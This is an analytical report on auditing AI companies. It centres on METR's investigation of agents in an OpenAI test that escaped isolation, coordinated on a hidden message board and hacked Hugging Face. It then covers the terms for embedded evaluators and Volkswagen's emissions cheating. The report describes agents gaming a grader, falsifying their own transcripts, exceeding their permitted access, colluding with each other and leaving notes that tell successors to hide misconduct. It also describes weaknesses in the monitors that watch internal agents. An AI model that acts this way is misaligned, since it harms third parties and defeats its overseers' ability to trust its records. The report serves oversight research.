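The Frontier Risk Report opens with a *redaction summary statement*, in which METR declares that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. If METR thought they had, it could issue a "qualified" statement, much as an accountant can qualify an opinion on a company's books. The statement is useful because it gives readers, who can't see what was removed, the word of someone who has seen it.

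METR acknowledges that the statement has limits. It judged for itself what counted as important, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention these removals in the text.

Any company could also withdraw without explanation until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading their private reports, METR could still have published a report on the other four and truthfully said that the participants had removed nothing important. There is no sign that this happened, but under these terms there would be no sign even if it had.

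METR says that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected the design. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report probably won't help readers much in judging which of the four is the riskiest. METR says it stands by its conclusions anyway. The auditor independence rules mentioned earlier, which cap the share of fees from any one client, would not detect this kind of dependence, because METR gets no fees but needs the companies' consent to assess them.

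METR "tentatively" planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of risk assessments, which has entries up to 26 August, includes the first report but not a second.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software, on tens of thousands of agents at once. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat. They found a place to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

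Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it made this public on 21 July.

OpenAI (2026) announced in an update of 29 July that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would assess how the models had behaved. For the resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues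 expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but carried on. None tried to alert a human, and a search of the records found three to six that considered it.

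In the first section's terms, this was more an investigation than an audit, because OpenAI had made no claim for METR to test and there was no standard to test against. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they collaborated, whether they concealed anything, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI proposed the last question and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

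### Getting a complete set of records

METR could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. It could not question the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. After further requests, METR had about 285. OpenAI's staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. METR also received everything on the main message board.

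METR could check these two sets of records against each other. If OpenAI had handed over the transcripts of all the relevant agents, every message on the board should have come from an agent whose transcript METR had. METR drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could match only three of those 15 to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. METR therefore warned in its draft that it might have missed important events.

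OpenAI had earlier turned down a request for a broader set of data, saying it would take too long to assemble. After the warning, it invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that used the board. A mechanical rule like this leaves a company less room to choose what an auditor sees. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the collection. With one failure in 100, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of messages from missing agents is about 4.7%. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

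This is the completeness problem from the first section, and METR's check addresses it well. To hide an agent, OpenAI would have had to remove its transcript, its messages, and any replies that revealed it. The check wouldn't detect a missing agent that had never posted on the board, because there would be no orphaned message. Agents also communicated in a few other places, though METR thinks these carried a small minority of the traffic.

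The board's contents may also have been altered before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. According to OpenAI, agents had by then obtained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, and could have edited or deleted messages. METR saw some failed attempts at this before 13 July and considers it unlikely that anyone altered the copy in a way that matters, but it could not rule this out. Its assessment did not cover transcripts from the days in question.

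### Records that the agents had falsified

About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, contained passages that the agents had falsified. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they believed would read their records to check whether they had solved their tasks properly. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR's investigators were reading the same kind of record for a different purpose, and they found the falsification only on their third visit, after their first search for deception had missed it.

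OpenAI had every reason to want accurate transcripts and attested that it had removed nothing from them, but it could not vouch for what its agents had written into them. An honest company can therefore give auditors false records without knowing it, which is a different risk from the deliberate tampering they normally worry about. Interviews with staff would not reveal the problem, because the staff were relying on the same records.

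All the falsified passages that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it may have missed skilful forgeries, which would be harder to detect. METR argues that agents would probably have produced intermediate cases as they progressed from crude tests to good forgeries, and it found none. This argument is reasonable, especially as the agents were sharing their methods on a board that METR could read. But METR did not search the board thoroughly for reports of success, and its automated search missed at least one falsification that it knew about from elsewhere. The true share is therefore likely to be somewhat above 7%.

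As far as METR could tell, the agents could not alter the record of what they had already done, though some tried. They also made little effort to disguise their chain of thought, which is why the investigators could follow so much of what happened. Auditors cannot safely count on either in later models. Their best protection is a second record, kept by a separate system, that the agents cannot reach.

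### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the average was two million, the 1,300 transcripts contained nearly two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read at a normal pace during working hours. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to read all of the analysis either, and METR says it made little use of the results of several of its twelve searches.

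The AI left a large amount of data out of an early chart and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to take the side of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious changes to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous label, and the AI's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

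Worse, the model that read the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let its transcripts pass through a competitor's system.

Relying on an AI to review transcripts weakens some of METR's conclusions more than others. When the AI reports that an agent falsified a record, a person can check the transcript, and a false alarm wastes only a little time. When the AI reports finding almost nothing, checking for missed cases means reading the material it didn't flag. METR's finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving humans, as opposed to automated checks, rests mostly on the AI having found few cases.

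Sampling can help, but not much with rare events. If auditors read 298 random passages that the AI passed over and find nothing, they can rule out only rates of about 1% or more (see the first section). An archive of a million passages could still contain nearly 10,000 cases. Auditors could also plant known examples and count how many the AI finds. The investigators read some randomly chosen passages, but they concede that their searches could have missed much clearer cases of deception, particularly if there were only a few.

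### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day that METR published its account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and confirming its contents was outside their scope. The two accounts agree on the main events, which models took part and the role of impossible tasks. OpenAI adds that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

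OpenAI disagrees with METR and Redwood about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. METR's explanation is better supported, because the agents had confirmed their method well before the attack began on 11 July. The difference matters for prevention, because a company worried about stolen answers would hide them, which would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

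OpenAI and METR also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found falsified passages in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received, but METR guessed that a grader would have read similar transcripts. It would be worth knowing which account is correct, because OpenAI's monitoring relies on such logs.

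Only OpenAI has given an account of the early signs and how its staff responded to them. Agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and by 26 May an internal team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests two days later. It says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that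 OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them.

METR concluded in the spring that agents could not withstand an active investigation. These events show that this is reassuring only if the company looks for trouble and stops it when it finds some. In June, OpenAI staff investigated, found the message board and let the run continue. When OpenAI investigated in earnest on 20 July, it began shutting down the agents' work within hours. The July agents don't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them deliberately and lost track only of what they were doing.

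### A fast inquiry on the company's terms

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's account except the general scope and terms of the work. Such a right removes some details from a report on four companies, but it could cover almost all of a report on one company's internal accident, where almost everything is non-public. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though METR's private report had used more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on drafts over more than three weeks, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places as a result.

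METR again included a redaction summary statement, saying that apart from what it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Those conclusions answer the seven agreed questions. One of the noted redactions concerns how the research model was trained and used, which may be the most important fact for anyone asking where the agents' behaviour came from.

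Critics object that OpenAI imposed restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. They would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can publish without the airline's permission. METR had outlined a broader inquiry in July. According to The Decoder, it would have examined whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs, whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The agreement with OpenAI left out all three questions. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected its judgement calls during drafting.

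Still, METR estimated that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. It started while OpenAI was still investigating and published 44 days after the attack ended. In that time it corrected the common belief that the agents were after the answers, and found that some of the records were false. With a slower inquiry, the evidence might have been harder to reconstruct, and the conclusions would have come too late to influence the repairs OpenAI was already making. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards.

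The speed was valuable, but it doesn't justify all of the terms. Limiting the questions saved time, but the rounds of comments and redactions that came with OpenAI's veto over non-public facts took up much of August. Investigators could still ask why staff let the run continue in June in a slower second inquiry, though under a voluntary arrangement OpenAI would have to agree to that too.

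## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access meant to resemble an employee's. This arrangement would settle access and terms in advance. In the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, METR had to ask OpenAI for each batch of records, and the two agreed on terms only after the attack. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-like access in September 2026. Anthropic has since given one evaluator access fairly close to that, while OpenAI has given four evaluators considerably less.

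Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said on 12 September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation GovAI. He made the promise in an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down, and he considers embedded evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed the same day with a promise of "employee-like access". The phrase is vague because different employees have different access. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean the access of staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or of senior researchers in *alignment*, the work of making models do what people intend.

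### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic named its first partner six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave and test their safeguards. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had acquired, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic conceded that many details were undecided, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

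On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, proposed some. More than 100 people signed its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Miles Brundage of AVERI. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. The company does not own or govern them, has no "other significant commercial business" with them, and does not make payment depend on their findings.
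2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods and terms, can speak to the company's board without a filter, and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only to protect a few listed interests, such as security and trade secrets, and only within a time limit.
4. Companies do not punish unflattering findings, for instance with a lawsuit, and evaluators can count on their funding continuing.
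5. Evaluators get the access of the company's own "highly privileged employees", including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Accenture doesn't appear to meet the first condition. In December 2025, it expanded its partnership with Anthropic. The two companies set up a joint business group to sell services built on Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model. Accenture also markets Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, publishing the finding could cost its parent company sales.

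A cap on fees would not detect this conflict. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the 10% or 15% caps mentioned earlier. Accenture can afford to lose Anthropic's fees much more easily than a small specialist firm could, but it also earns money from Claude's reputation, which a small specialist usually does not.

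Anthropic says in its defence that the work is urgent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that it also expects to have several evaluators at once. A second evaluator would help if it examined the same things as Accenture and had no stake in Claude. By October, however, Anthropic itself was naming independence as a requirement for evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains this as holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, a requirement that Accenture also fails because Anthropic pays it.

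### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals.

OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was still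 finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The researchers call these reasons a pretext. In posts collected by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak writes that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies. In a letter described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers write that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

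OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals may harm embedded evaluation. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them things that aren't written down, and employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders. If OpenAI is right, it could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, because without them cautious employees will say very little.

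### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

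Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are better for METR than those Anthropic seems to have wanted at first. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, the news agency had revealed earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

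Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The phrase "embedded evaluators at Anthropic" could therefore refer to organisations with very different powers.

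David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's own independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It can probably afford to refuse such money, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Even so, METR can assess only the companies that give it access.

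### The effect of redaction

A METR report published on 5 November gives an idea of how redaction works in practice. It came from an earlier agreement, separate from the embedded team. For about eleven weeks, METR analysed internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

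Anthropic redacted much of the support for this. In its report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR warns that the redactions include some of the findings "that most informed our conclusions about risk". Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment about whether the doubling will continue, and METR's team was uncertain and partly divided.

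Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risk METR was describing. The second argument is good, since even a disinterested editor might have cut the same passages. But Anthropic has a stake in what is published, and readers can't tell which passages it cut for which reason. A second outside organisation could read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The public would then no longer have to depend on METR alone, and the secrets would be almost as safe.

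### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describes their different tasks. METR will search OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. A second METR assessment, of the monitors, was still under discussion.

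Transluce, a research lab, will check whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results in release decisions. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will look for signs that models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public still needs someone else to report on whether they are safe.

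Four of the arrangements, two at each company, compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models, code and training data** | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams see them; no model architecture | Planned access comparable to an employee's, including to models in training | Relevant code, datasets and training records; unfinished versions of agreed models | Unfinished versions, training records and monitoring records from one large training run |
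| **Staff and messages** | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as to colleagues | Planned direct conversations with staff | Approved employees only; no internal Slack | No internal Slack |
| **Duration** | Amodei has promised an ongoing arrangement | Investment planned over five years | Four months | First phase limited to one training run |
| **Funding** | METR's own funds | Anthropic pays | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | METR accepts no payment |
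| **Publication** | No approval needed | Narrower rights than METR's | Two reports with independent conclusions | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories; METR may dispute a redaction in public | Details still open in September | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential material |

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's agreement is the most specific of those at OpenAI. Six Apollo researchers will test four claims about *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the rules and safeguards that keep it or its successors under human control. OpenAI has to show that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

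To test the first claim, Apollo can read training data, see which behaviour earned rewards, and question versions of a model saved at different points in training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users. An assessor with the training records could look for tasks in which hiding an error earned a higher reward than admitting it.

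The second claim is harder to establish because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. That is one reason to look at the third claim, about what models did during real work. But the third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model can plan subversion without leaving readable signs, a search of the records will find nothing whether or not it tried.

Suppose the records Apollo may see cover 60% of internal use, and a search detects 70% of the attempts in them. The probability of catching a single attempt is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. By the formula in the first section, finding nothing would lower an initial suspicion of 20% only to about 13%. The 60% and 70% figures are invented, but actual coverage depends partly on OpenAI, because the agreement limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions. Within those limits, OpenAI may still withhold material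 because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo's access to people is narrower still. It can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest candidates for approval. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who has noticed something wrong and doesn't want their manager to know who mentioned it.

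Apollo also cannot publish what approved employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement confirming it. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a team had ignored a warning during training. Apollo can report this if it finds the warning and the lack of a response in the records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said.

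This is uncomfortably close to EY's reliance on Wirecard's own explanation in 2016. But when OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is a protection EY's readers lacked.

How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI declines to confirm harmless points. Suppose one in five of the points Apollo raises is a real problem, and OpenAI declines to confirm 90% of the real problems. If it declines to confirm only 5% of the harmless points, a refusal means an 82% chance of a real problem. If it declines to confirm half of them, the chance is only 31%. Routine refusals make each one weaker evidence of a problem, so it would help if Apollo published how many attestations it requested and received.

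Apollo will write one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can redact confidential information from both, including evidence that supports a conclusion. Apollo didn't say when the four-month pilot would begin. Even if it began on the day of the announcement, it would run until mid-March 2027, so for now critics can judge it only by its terms.

### What a test before release cannot show

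Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models shortly before release, with the same kind of access that customers have. These tests show how a model responds to the evaluator's questions, but they reveal little about how it came to behave that way or what the company does with it internally.

Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model cannot rule out scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. A finished model may behave well because training removed a bad tendency or because it taught the model to conceal that tendency. Earlier versions can help distinguish the two, especially if the tendency was obvious halfway through training and then disappeared from view without any change in the rewards that had caused it. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives a related example in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo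 Research*. A model may do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, but evaluators would need the training data and logs to tell whether the developer trained it for that particular test.

An evaluator on site can also examine safeguards that a company uses only internally. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to study the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Tests of a released model would not have uncovered these, because customers don't use that monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the patches, which they could have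 tested during a longer stay.

The terms of that pilot were stricter than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI required the researchers to be accompanied, and their OpenAI-issued devices could not leave the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. Some of this caution is reasonable, given that METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on a company's own machines protects against such theft better than sending the material out, and Charnock and colleagues count this as an advantage of embedding.

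Embedded evaluators can also examine a company's decisions. If they had been at OpenAI in June, they might have questioned the decision to let the agents' run continue. Many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that embedded evaluators could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They might have, but only by recognising a danger that OpenAI's own staff missed and then reaching someone with the authority to stop the run.

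### How the terms measure up

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect both sides, what they publish, and whom they alert when they find something serious. A company can offer generous terms on the first six without giving evaluators anyone to alert.

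The paper recommends that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's programme concentrates on alignment, with some work on monitoring. The paper also recommends that evaluators get whatever comparable employees can see, plus anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. METR's access at Anthropic is close to that of comparable employees, whereas Apollo's starts from a list of agreed material.

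The paper also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. It accepts periodic visits only as a temporary measure. The four months at OpenAI might qualify if another visit follows. For emergencies, the paper recommends that a senior employee be accountable for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. It proposes eventually adding a government body for cases in which everyone else has failed to act. In its letter, the Forum also demands direct contact with the board, which might have been fast enough in June, when a quarterly report would have come too late.

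OpenAI does well on the Forum's second condition, since it has chosen four organisations with different skills, but it falls short on the fifth. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Access to those messages would particularly help with the completeness problem, because staff may mention a model or an incident there that nobody has disclosed to the auditors.

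Apollo's principles also call for evaluators to have the same access as employees, including all relevant data and logs, even when a developer wants to hide unfavourable information. Apollo accepted less, and describes the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Transluce is in a similar position, since its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in September. Both organisations presumably decided that limited access was better than none. The choice is understandable, but it shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when the company can pick someone else.

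OpenAI has responded to its critics by saying that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". No regulator or accepted authority has set a standard, and Anthropic also said in September that none existed. But the Forum had published its conditions two months before OpenAI announced the agreements, and Altman had set a standard himself when he promised employee-like access. Korbak calls that promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back. He has a grievance against the company, but Mowshowitz reaches much the same view and points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

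The second half, the promise to deepen access, is easier to check. OpenAI's first phase covers a few models and questions, and a later phase could add unrestricted contact with staff, access to internal messages or a permanent team. If Apollo's next agreement has the same list of approved employees, the promise will look much weaker.

Another reason for OpenAI's caution may have been that anything an evaluator writes down could end up in court. California sued the company in the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on what happens when the law compels disclosure, which would give companies one less reason to withhold damaging information from evaluators.

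### Getting too close

Evaluators who share an office with a team for months tend to pick up its assumptions about which risks are serious. They may also hesitate to embarrass people they like, or hope to work for the company one day. This is *capture*, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, often without noticing. METR has admitted to a similar problem even without being permanently based at the companies. Its concern for good relations with them affected what it left out of the Frontier Risk Report.

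Some of the causes have known remedies. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Charnock and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, mainly to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a rival. If these periods also covered jobs at the company under assessment, they would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Friendship is harder to regulate, but two evaluators who must report their disagreements, as the Forum recommends, are less likely than one to develop a blind spot.

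Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Anthropic's arrangement is weaker in one respect, because METR is there by invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator or send the inspectors home. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

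Apollo plans to have six people work for four months, which amounts to two years of one person's work. Reading the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack alone would have taken one person about 65 years. Embedded evaluators will therefore have to sample, rely on AI to do most of the reading, and ask employees where to look. Asking employees takes the least effort, and evaluators are most likely to get useful answers if they can speak to anyone in private.

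A long stay makes such conversations easier, because people confide in someone they know, but it also makes capture more likely. Rotating individual evaluators while their organisation stays would be a sensible compromise, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems, and experienced auditors are already scarce.

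## Tests that a product recognises or outgrows

Good access doesn't help an evaluator much if the system behaves well only during tests. Car regulators ran into this problem before AI evaluators did. In the United States, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. About 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had this software, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, at up to 40 times the legal limit.

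### How Volkswagen kept passing

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model in the United States. It submits its own test results, and the agency repeats some of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a speed schedule set out in federal regulations, which lasts 1,874 seconds for the main urban test. A fixed schedule lets the agency compare cars fairly, but a dishonest engineer can also learn from it exactly what the test looks like. *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, in Scientific American, quotes the EPA's violation notice, which says the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. Steering wheel position can reveal a test because a car on rollers can run for miles without anybody steering it.

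The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) gives the agency's three reasons for missing the cheating. Diesels were a very small share of all cars and didn't seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, although the rules required it to. The agency also relied on its standard tests and had no way to detect software that recognised them.

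The disclosure rule makes sense for honest companies, which may legally weaken the pollution controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine, but it relies on dishonest companies to report their own cheating. The EPA had reason to expect some cheating, since it had been bringing cases over defeat devices since 1973, including one against Volkswagen in 1974. It also retested cars already in use, but that did not expose the software either, presumably because the retests followed the same driving schedules as the original tests.

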